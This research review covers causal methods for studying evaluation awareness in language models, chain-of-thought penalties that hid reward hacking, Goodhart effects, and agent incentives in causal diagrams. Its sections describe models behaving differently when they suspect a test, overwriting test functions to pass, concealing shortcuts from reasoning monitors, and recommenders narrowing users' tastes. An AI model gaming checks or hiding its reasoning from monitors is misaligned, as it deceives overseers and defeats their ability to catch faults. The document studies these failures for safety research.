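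Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, questions whether probes detect awareness of being tested. Researchers often train them to separate benchmark questions from chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and then had another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but it did not classify any of the test prompts that looked like conversation as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed how the probe classified them.

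Devbunova then trained a second probe on data that included both tests and real requests in each format. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational tests. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept, but all the conversational tests came from a single dataset of dialogues, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. By contrast, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that probes on a larger Llama model correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. Heidari and colleagues avoided the format problem when building their direction by using paired prompts. However, the MASK prompts and real conversations still differ in topic, style and length,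 any of which could affect the score.

Written awareness can also change while the internal direction stays almost the same. In the Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues found nearly identical directions at every stage from supervised fine-tuning onwards (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). Yet the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses that showed any written awareness rose from 3.4% after fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues also found much more written awareness in these models after reinforcement learning than before it. A developer who tracks only written awareness could therefore mistake a change in what a model writes for a change in what it can recognise.

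### Inserting and removing the remark

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of eight open models on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted remarks about being tested into reasoning that had none. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of the editing itself, they used a control in which the inserted remarks were about the model's own thinking but unrelated to tests. Inserted about a third of the way into the reasoning, the remarks about being tested had almost no effect on any benchmark. Cohen's ω, a measure of how much two sets of answers differ, was at most 0.06, below the 0.1 that conventionally counts as small.

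The same remark had more effect at the very start of the reasoning, where it made noncommittal answers to political questions 11.3 points more common. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. That would explain the pattern, but an early remark could also have more effect because more reasoning follows it.

To remove awareness, they cut the reasoning off before the first remark about being tested and resampled until the model finished without one. The effects were again small (ω of at most 0.12). This intervention is less clean than inserting a sentence, because the remarks kept reappearing and the models often reached the limit of 20 attempts. Requiring all the remaining text to be free of remarks is also a form of selection, unlike resampling a single sentence, because later remarks also depend on what the model writes after the cut.

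Zhuang and Aranguri had this problem with Qwen3-32B. After they cut a remark, it came back in 66% of the continuations, and in more than half of those it came back in the next sentence. When the original remark was about a test of abilities, the model refused in 54.0% of the continuations where the remark came back and 32.9% of the others. Zhuang and Aranguri drew no causal conclusion, because the two groups of continuations probably differed in other ways. Selection of this kind would tend to exaggerate the effect of removing awareness, so it is unlikely to explain why Knecht and colleagues found so little effect.

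Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion in 2026. They sampled continuations of Kimi K2.5's reasoning on FORTRESS from just before and just after the remark, and found that the remark itself changed how often the model complied, according to Zhuang and Aranguri. Knecht and colleagues included Kimi K2.5 among the eight models they tested, and found that the remark hardly affected its answers on safety. The benchmarks could explain the difference. Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks, and their models rarely behaved unsafely, so a remark could do little to make them safer. Applying both methods to the same prompts would show whether the benchmarks are the reason.

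Qwen3-32B was the exception among the eight models and accounted for most of the effect on safety. Zhuang and Aranguri's main experiment used this model, so its results may not be typical. For each of the 52 FORTRESS requests, they took one response that did not mention a test, replaced a sentence in its reasoning and sampled 50 continuations. The new sentence always began "Wait, the user might be testing", and they tried 12 endings, including these:

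| Ending of the inserted sentence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "my abilities" | 55.0% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "if I can generate such content" | 61.6% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The inserted words clearly affected refusal, with a difference of 21.9 points between the first row and the last. The effect varied widely between requests, and removing the 21 requests that contributed most reduced the difference to 4.6 points. Zhuang and Aranguri conclude that suspecting a test of safety affects the model differently from suspecting a test of abilities. But the two endings with the highest refusal rates mention refusing or harmful content, and Zhuang and Aranguri concede that "my ability to refuse" is an obvious nudge. The other four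 safety endings raised refusal by no more than 3 points compared with the plain "me", as did "if I can generate such content", which they had classed as a test of abilities. Much of the difference may therefore come from reminding the model of refusal or harm.

The experiment is less informative about whether awareness of any kind increases refusal. With each of the 12 endings, the model refused more often than in the original 52 responses (42.3%). But the experiment included no neutral sentence for comparison, so some of the increase may come from interrupting the reasoning with "Wait".

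If editing a model's written reasoning did not change its behaviour, that would still leave untested whether the model's internal awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. Resampling their main model's reasoning removed every detected mention of testing, but the model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The models had learned to act on the context, and they still did so when they did not write about it.

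### Changing the activations

The simplest way to lower internal awareness would be to tell the model that it is talking to a real user. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that this works only partly. Models whose instructions said they were deployed still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. The figure was 13 to 27 percentage points higher when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher than in an ordinary style. Changing what a model is told is therefore not the same as setting its awareness, and evaluators have turned to steering instead.

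Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, steered a model whose awareness of being tested was known to affect its behaviour. They first trained it on documents saying that it uses type hints in tests but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test. Further training reinforced this behaviour. When they steered the model away from evaluation awareness, it behaved as if deployed even with the cue present. They had built the steering vector from the original model, before it learned to link tests with type hints, so the vector probably worked through awareness rather than acting on type hints directly. Steering can therefore suppress an effect of awareness on behaviour where one exists, but an ordinary model may not have one.

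For ordinary models, the results conflict. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model wrote less about being tested and its behaviour became more misaligned, as one would expect if awareness of being tested had been making it behave better.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that steering a model away from awareness of being tested can make it behave worse or better, depending on the model. It raised the share of harmful tasks Qwen3 carried out in realistic scenarios from 20.1% to 41.8%. For QwQ, another reasoning model, it reduced the share from 36.2% to 28.8%, while steering towards awareness increased it to 56.3%. They suggest that some models comply more readily when they suspect a test because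 nothing real seems to be at stake.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) compares nine ways of building a steering vector for Kimi K2.5. One vector, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, changed the model's awareness of being tested and its harmfulness together. Another reduced harmfulness at every strength, whether it raised or lowered awareness, so the change in awareness cannot explain the reduction.

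A steering vector can give a wrong estimate of how test awareness affects behavior if it also changes something else that affects behavior. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse is r + b × a, where r is a refusal signal in its activations, a is its awareness of being tested and b is the effect of that awareness. A vector lowers a by 1 and, because it overlaps with the refusal direction, also lowers r by 0.5. The tendency to refuse then falls by 0.5 + b. If b is zero, it falls by 0.5, and a researcher who assumes that the vector changes only awareness will conclude that b is 0.5. The researcher can't catch this mistake by checking that awareness fell, because the vector does lower awareness as intended.

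Baek and colleagues used steering to find out why models act differently when monitored. A model might be scheming, which means hiding its goals so that nobody changes them, or it might be sycophantic and give researchers what it thinks they want. They steered GPT-OSS-20B with sparse-autoencoder features linked to each motive, and both kinds increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts, which doesn't favour either explanation. They measured how well the model recognised tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether awareness affects misbehaviour. Some of the increase could also have come from steering disturbing the model in a general way. Zhuang and Aranguri mention that when Read and colleagues replicated Hua and colleagues' method in 2026, unrelated vectors had as much effect as vectors designed to suppress awareness.

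Baek and colleagues also measured feature activations without changing them. Features about being rated were more active in responses from monitored conversations than in those from unmonitored ones (0.07 against 0.04), while features about getting caught hardly differed (0.15 against 0.14). Baek and colleagues take this as support for the sycophancy explanation. However, the responses came from a 2024 dataset that predates GPT-OSS-20B, so GPT-OSS-20B was only processing another model's text, and its activations tell us little about why the other model responded as it did.

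### Splitting the effect on refusal

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the effects that steering mixes together by changing individual neurons instead of adding a vector. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences about being tested with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked the neurons by the difference. They fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average value outside those sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced written awareness to at most 1.4%, from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

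The researchers also steered QwQ-32B with a vector built by Hua and colleagues' method. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the two interventions compared as follows:

| | Written awareness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| Steering away from awareness | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| Fixing 10,000 neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Both interventions reduced refusal by about 8 points, although steering barely changed written awareness and fixing the neurons nearly eliminated it. Fixing only 1,000 neurons sharply reduced written awareness but hardly changed refusal. Refusal evidently doesn't depend on written awareness alone.

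Fixing the neurons' activity could reduce refusal by removing the model's remarks about being tested, by weakening its internal awareness of the test, or by weakening refusal directly. The last is possible because each neuron adds a constant vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. Among the top 10,000 neurons, 0.43% had vectors strongly aligned with the refusal direction, compared with 0.09% of random neurons.

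To measure the direct route, Feng and colleagues ran a second version of the intervention. Let Δ be the change that fixing the neurons makes to a layer's output, and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The plain version adds Δ, and the second version adds

Δ − (r̂·Δ)r̂

This changes everything in the output except its component along the refusal direction. Written awareness of being tested stayed low in both versions, so any difference in refusal between them comes from that component.

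They applied both versions to 440 harmful requests from the benchmark SorryBench, with three responses to each. Let A be the refusal rate without an intervention, B the rate with the plain version and C the rate with the refusal component preserved. The total change splits into

B − A = (C − A, from responses that mentioned a test without the intervention) + (C − A, from the other responses) + (B − C)

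With 10,000 neurons fixed, the refusal rates A, B and C were 59.7%, 54.0% and 57.3%. Across 1,320 responses, the plain version therefore removed about 75 refusals, and preserving the refusal component restored about 43 of them (57%). Of the 32 not restored, about 3 were in responses that had originally mentioned a test and 29 were in responses that had not. Across three sizes of intervention, the refusal component accounted for 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals and the written remarks for 4% to 10%. The remaining 39% to 47% came from internal awareness or other internal changes.

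Written remarks account for a small share partly because only 108 of the 1,320 responses contained one. About 3% of those 108 responses stopped being refusals, compared with 2% of the others, so there is no sign that losing the remark had much effect of its own. Even the count of 3 refusals may be too high, because responses with a remark are nearly always refusals, and some would have complied on a second try without any intervention. But the statistical uncertainty allows for up to about 9 refusals, and the remarks could account for a larger share on a benchmark where models mention tests in half of their responses.

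Two other tests also suggest that the model's remarks about being tested don't cause it to refuse. On requests where the model mentioned no test, with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons left it at 54.5%. In the second test, the researchers let the model write its first remark and fixed the neurons only from then on. Refusal stayed within about 2 percentage points of its original level of around 95%. The decision whether to refuse had apparently been made by then, as Knecht and colleagues suspected.

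It is less clear how much of the drop comes from internal awareness. Feng and colleagues checked this with a probe. Fixing the 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score on the prompts by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the apparent loss of awareness could be general disturbance. They therefore treat the 39% to 47% as an upper limit on the effect through internal awareness.

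The interpretation of the refusal component depends on why the neurons push towards refusal. If the reason is unrelated to tests, the component is a side effect, and preserving it gives a better estimate of what awareness does. But if recognising a test normally causes refusal through this push, the component is a mediator, and preserving it hides part of the effect the researchers want to measure, just as controlling for halted runs hid the effect of reviewing agents. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the same neurons carry both signals. Its results are compatible with awareness causing nearly all of the 5.7-point drop or almost none of it.

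### What an evaluator can infer from a steered test

Internal awareness can still affect a model's behavior after a remark is edited, while steering can change awareness, the remark and refusal together. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the larger effects of steering. The opposite results for QwQ are harder to reconcile. Steering away from awareness made the model refuse less often in Feng and colleagues' experiment but carry out fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's. The two teams built their vectors differently and measured different outcomes, and an agent can fail at a task without refusing it. Still, if both vectors had only lowered awareness, we would expect the model to behave better in both experiments or worse in both.

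A steered test estimates how the steered model behaves on test prompts. It predicts how the original model behaves in deployment only if the vector lowers awareness and affects behaviour in no other way. An unchanged refusal rate is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that awareness fell. On AgentHarm, steering reduced written awareness only from 14% to 11%, so an unchanged refusal rate would have shown very little. A fall in written awareness isn't enough evidence that awareness fell, since Montoya and colleagues' models kept acting on the context after the written remarks about being tested had gone.

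If the steered model behaves worse, it may have been behaving well only because it detected the test, or the vector may have weakened its refusals directly. Steering with random vectors of the same size shows how much of the change comes from general disturbance to the model. An evaluator can also apply the original vector to harmful requests that the model already takes to be real. If the vector works only by lowering test awareness, it should change refusals little on these requests, so a large drop in refusals would suggest a direct effect.

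Evaluators should also check which kind of test awareness remains after they reduce it. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from awareness, the share of its remaining remarks about the test that didn't specify what was being tested rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. They warn that the same percentage reduction in awareness can accompany quite different behaviour.

Making the tests more realistic avoids interfering with the model's activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B showed awareness in 18.7% of responses when the prompts contained eight cues suggesting an evaluation and in 1.0% when they contained none. Rewriting a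 prompt can also directly affect whether the model refuses, for instance by making a request sound less harmful, so the evaluator has to keep the request itself the same.

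## A training penalty applied to what a model writes about its shortcuts

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, and models sometimes learn to pass it without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that check their code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often write about these shortcuts in their chain of thought, so developers can find many of them by reading it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote less about shortcuts, but there is no sign that it took fewer.

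### What the percentages measure

The details come from a passage of the report that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Between the start and the end of the run:

- Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent.
- Features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common.
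- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

It is easy to misread the 61% as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed, but it measures how often certain words appeared. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all shortcuts, so they leave the total open. Suppose the model took 10,000 shortcuts on some set of tasks at the start. The end of the run could then have looked like any of these:

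| | All shortcuts | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 8,880 | 1,120 |
| End, if mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% | 5,445 | 3,463 | 1,982 |
| End, if the total stayed the same | 10,000 | 6,360 | 3,640 |
| End, if the total rose by 26% | 12,600 | 8,014 | 4,586 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts increased unless the total fell by more than 69%, since 11.2 / 36.4 is about 0.31. The second row would mean that shortcuts nearly halved, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in hack-like solutions. The last row fits that rise. Its 10% fall in mentioned shortcuts is compatible with a 61% fall in vocabulary if the model used fewer such words per response or stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't take. But honest solutions can share features with hacked ones, so the 26% is only a rough guide to the total.

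Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts. Hack-related mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also made shortcuts more common, because the ordinary reward for passing could have done that by itself.

### Changing an effect without changing its cause

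Let the "plan" be whatever in the model's activations leads it to take a shortcut. The simplest graph for a single response is

mention ← plan → shortcut

The plan is a common cause of the shortcut and the mention, so a mention is good evidence of a shortcut even though it doesn't cause one. A penalty that only makes the model less likely to mention its plans is a soft intervention on the mention, and the graph implies that the number of shortcuts stays the same.

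A hypothetical example compares the penalty with a measure that acts earlier in the causal chain. A model takes shortcuts in 2,000 of 10,000 runs. It also mentions shortcuts in 2% of its honest runs, perhaps to reject them. The penalty changes the share of its shortcuts that the model mentions by as much as it did in Google's run. The other measure closes half of the loopholes that make shortcuts possible.

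| | Shortcuts | Runs with a mention | Shortcut rate with a mention | Shortcut rate without one | Share of shortcuts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 1,936 | 92% | 2.8% | 88.8% |
| Penalty on mentions | 2,000 | 1,432 | 89% | 8.5% | 63.6% |
| Half of the loopholes closed | 1,000 | 1,068 | 83% | 1.3% | 88.8% |

Mentions become rarer whether a measure reduces shortcuts or only stops the model from writing about them, so counting mentions can't show whether the measure has worked. After the penalty, a mention is still strong evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of honesty than it was before. A developer who kept using the old rates of 92% and 2.8% would estimate about 1,550 shortcuts and report a 22% improvement even though there was none.

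Closing loopholes changes the old rates too, because it makes shortcuts rarer. It doesn't change the last column, because that column describes the arrow from plan to mention. To measure the values in that column, developers need a way to find shortcuts without reading the reasoning, such as inspecting the code or planting loopholes whose use they can detect.

If the developer leaves the model unchanged and discards every response that mentions a shortcut, 2.8% of the remaining responses contain a shortcut. This is conditioning, so the conditional rate from the original model applies. If the developer instead trains the model, and the training changes only what the model writes, the shortcut rate stays at 20%.

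### Removing the opportunity or the reward

*Steering RL Training* describes a loophole that researchers built to compare remedies for reward hacking. The model can pass the tests for each programming problem by overwriting run_tests(), the function that contains them.

A developer could remove the opportunity by running the tests from a copy that the model cannot change. This stops the shortcut whatever the model plans. The model might still try, and its reasoning would then mention plans that fail, which would be useful for the developer to see.

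Alternatively, the developer could remove the reward by giving no credit to solutions that overwrite the function. The shortcut remains possible, so its rate falls only as training continues. Mentions of it should also fall, because the model plans it less often. But this works only for shortcuts that the grader detects. Training favours any kinds the grader misses, and the developer is again training against an indicator, this time the grader's verdict.

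### Causal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. In the extremal form, selection moves into a range where the relationship no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship, and in the adversarial form, an agent with different goals breaks it.

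Causal Goodhart has three variants, depending on where the regulator intervenes. The regulator can act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and two tests become less correlated. It can also fix a variable on the path from goal to metric, or change the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model, which scores answers during training, may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimising for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

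In Google's run, the intended goal was fewer shortcuts, and the absence of any mention of them was part of the metric. Nobody edited the reasoning by hand, so the closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification is the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In such cases, an incentive leads an agent to change another cause of the metric, which the regulator overlooked because it had been constant. Here that cause would be how openly the model writes about its plans.

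Manheim and Garrabrant classify cobra effects as adversarial Goodhart, but the figures from Google's run are not evidence that the model hid anything deliberately. Training would favour shortcuts the model doesn't mention even if the model had no notion of a penalty. Agents that do choose a new strategy when the rules change raise further problems.

### Why a penalty can help at first

The causal graph for a single response isn't enough to predict the effect of training. Training can teach the model to take a shortcut without mentioning it, or to stop taking the shortcut. Which one it learns depends on the reward each kind of response receives.

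In the invented example, 2.24% of runs initially contain an unmentioned shortcut and 78.4% are honest runs without a mention. Suppose training eliminates every response with a mention, and multiplies the frequency of shortcuts relative to honest runs by a factor k, which is larger the better shortcuts pay and the longer training lasts. The final shortcut rate is

2.24k / (2.24k + 78.4)

If shortcuts earn no more reward than honest work, k is 1 and the rate of shortcuts falls from 20% to 2.8%, the same as if the developer had discarded the responses that mention shortcuts. With k = 10 the rate is 22%, compared with 71% without the penalty. With k = 100 it is 74%, compared with 96%. Under these assumptions, the penalty always reduces shortcuts relative to training without it, but if shortcuts earn much more reward than honest work, long training produces a model that takes them most of the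 time and never mentions them.

The calculation assumes that training only changes the proportions of responses the model already gives. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, a question researchers have mostly debated qualitatively.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in March 2025, after training a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They compared ordinary training with training that also penalised the model when a second model, monitoring its chain of thought, found signs of cheating. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under stronger pressure it kept cheating at a significant rate and hid its intentions from the monitor. The comparison with ordinary training is good evidence that the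 penalty caused the concealment.

As a remedy, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can also make the reasoning misleading, in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the output depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a mitigation for each.

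A model's written reasoning can misdescribe its behaviour even without a monitor. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from departing too far from its original behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. One plausible reason is that the original model would have written that kind of reasoning, so keeping it and changing only the solution incurred a smaller penalty than changing both.

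### When rewarding an indicator changes the behaviour

Rewarding an indicator works if the model can change it only by changing its cause. Suppose a developer rewards code for passing hidden tests that the model can neither read nor alter, and that are thorough enough for only correct code to pass. Passing is just an indicator of correctness, but the graph is

correct code → tests pass

and no other arrow into "tests pass" is within the model's control. The reward therefore favours correct code. The run_tests() loophole adds a second arrow, from overwriting the function to passing, and the same reward can then favour overwriting instead.

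A penalty on mentions can also work if the graph contains an arrow from the mention to the shortcut. Some shortcuts may be so complicated that the model can take them only by working through them in writing. The written reasoning is then a mediator, and a model that stops writing about the shortcut can no longer take it. In the experiments with edited reasoning, answers depended on the written reasoning for some tasks but not others, so the penalty might eliminate difficult shortcuts and only hide easy ones. It would eliminate fewer shortcuts as models learn to do more without writing it down.

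*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggests that training on reasoning can affect behaviour in the other direction. A model became more prone to reward hacking even though the solutions it was trained on contained no hacks. In the reasoning that came with those solutions, 50% of the traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. If that reasoning caused the increase, then changing what a model writes during training can change what it does later. This could happen without an arrow from mention to shortcut within a single response, because training on the text also alters the weights that produce the plans.

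### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning more informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure need not end in concealment. It proposes rewarding the mutual information between the reasoning Z and the output O for a given prompt X, written I(O; Z | X). This is the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If Y is some property of the output, such as whether it takes a shortcut, then

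I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right measures how much a monitor can learn about the shortcut. The second covers everything else that the reasoning reveals about the output. Training can raise the total by raising only the second term, so the first term may not improve for a particular Y. The first term can't fall if training adds relevant information to the reasoning without removing any, an assumption the paper describes as reasonable. In the extreme case, the reasoning could score well by repeating the output, without explaining anything.

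Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested an objective of this kind on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. It restored most or all of the monitor's lost performance. In models they had not altered this way, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict from both the reasoning and probes on the activations. These results limit the pessimistic reading of Google's run, since training can also strengthen the link between reasoning and behaviour.

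However, mutual information measures only association. Anwar and Bakker found that their gains coincided with more faithful reasoning, but only intervening on the reasoning can show whether correcting it would change the output.

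## Predicting interventions on agents that adapt to them

The do-operator replaces one equation in a causal model and keeps the rest. Some of the equations it keeps may describe choices, which can change in response. If a company starts auditing its agents' work, an agent that used to cheat may stop, or it may cheat in a way the audits miss. The company's estimate of how the agent behaves is then out of date, even if it was accurate before the audits began.

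An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. To predict the effect of a safety measure, an analyst has to know what the measure does under the current policy and how the policy will change in response. The policy can change even if the agent doesn't reason about the measure, because training can favour whatever still earns a reward, as it did in Google's run with a penalty on written reasoning.

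### Decisions and utilities in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision nodes for an agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict what a system will try to influence. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, at which point the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model.

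One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. The posts (D) influence what the user wants (O), and both affect the number of clicks (U), so the arrows are D → O, O → U and D → U. The designers want the system to suit the user's tastes, but it can also earn clicks by changing them. Suppose that varied posts leave a user's tastes broad, that outrage posts make them narrow, and that the click rates are:

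| | If tastes are broad | If tastes are narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 50% | 30% |
| Outrage posts | 45% | 80% |

Varied posts therefore get a click rate of 50% and outrage posts 80%, so a system that maximises clicks shows outrage posts. It does so only because outrage posts change the user's tastes. If those tastes stayed broad, outrage posts would get a click rate of 45%.

That comparison is the idea behind the instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive on O if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

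E[U(O_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here pa is what the agent observes, and U(O_d) is the utility when the agent follows its policy but O takes the value it would have had under d. In the example, d is showing varied posts, and the two sides are 45% and 80%. The difference is a natural indirect effect, like the effect that reviewing agents has through halting them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node, as in posts → tastes → clicks. Whether the incentive is actually present then depends on the numbers assigned to the diagram. If broad and narrow users clicked equally often on each kind of post, for example, the system would gain nothing by changing tastes. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on the diagram being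 right.

Both halves of the path are necessary, since an agent might benefit from controlling a variable it cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition that required only that the agent would benefit from controlling the variable. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so.

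### Removing the incentive to change tastes

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original tastes, so that changing the user doesn't increase the reward. The model has to predict the user's reaction to each post in isolation, because otherwise the reward would again depend on how earlier posts influenced the user.

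Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this. The designers name a "delicate" part of the world, Z, that the agent should not use as a means to an end. They then choose a default action ā and train the agent to maximise

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the utility of action a with Z as it would have been under the default. With varied posts as the default, tastes stay broad in this calculation, so varied posts score 50% and outrage posts 45%. The agent shows varied posts and has no incentive to narrow anyone's tastes. It can still respond to tastes that it didn't cause. A user who arrives with narrow tastes would get outrage posts, which score 80% against 30%.

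The most obvious drawback is worse performance by the original measure, here a click rate of 50% instead of 80%. In a toy problem from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing someone into a river. The ordinary agent does so and earns a reward of 10, while the agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1, as intended. In a simulation of content recommendation, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time.

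Preferences still changed in that simulation, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing an incentive does not remove side effects. If outrage posts got 55% from users with broad tastes, instead of 45%, a recommender with the path-specific objective would choose them for their immediate appeal, and tastes would narrow anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They concede that stability is hard to prove.

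The designers also have to estimate Z(ā), the tastes a user would have had under the default. Experiments cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the estimate requires a simulation or further assumptions. Deciding which parts of a person count as delicate is an ethical choice that the mathematics does not determine.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system changes a user's preferences. The method compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the shift in any one step and the cumulative total. This cap would also cover side effects, but someone has to choose the baseline.

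### Whether the agents know about the intervention

When several agents pursue their own goals, the effect of an intervention depends partly on which of them know about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two cases. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have settled on their policies, so they cannot respond to it. To predict its effect, an analyst works out what the agents will do in the original situation and then makes the change. With a pre-policy intervention, the agents know about the change when they choose their policies, so the analyst makes the change first and then works out what they will do.

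Their main example is a job market. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm can see only whether a worker went to university. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away. In one equilibrium (a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own), everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Workers then get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average.

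Suppose a lottery now sends a random half of workers to university and keeps the rest out. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it goes on hiring only graduates. The graduates get 3.5 on average and the others get nothing, so the overall average falls to 1.75. If the firm knows, it realises that it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody, and workers get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average. The same lottery halves the workers' average payoff or raises it, depending on whether the firm knows about it.

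Hammond and colleagues represent this by adding nodes to the graph for each agent's policy and for the mechanisms behind the other variables. An arrow into a policy node shows what the agent takes into account when choosing its policy. A post-policy intervention sets an ordinary variable, and a pre-policy intervention changes one of the added nodes. So the do-operator still works once the graph includes the arrow from the intervention to the firm's policy, which the original graph lacked.

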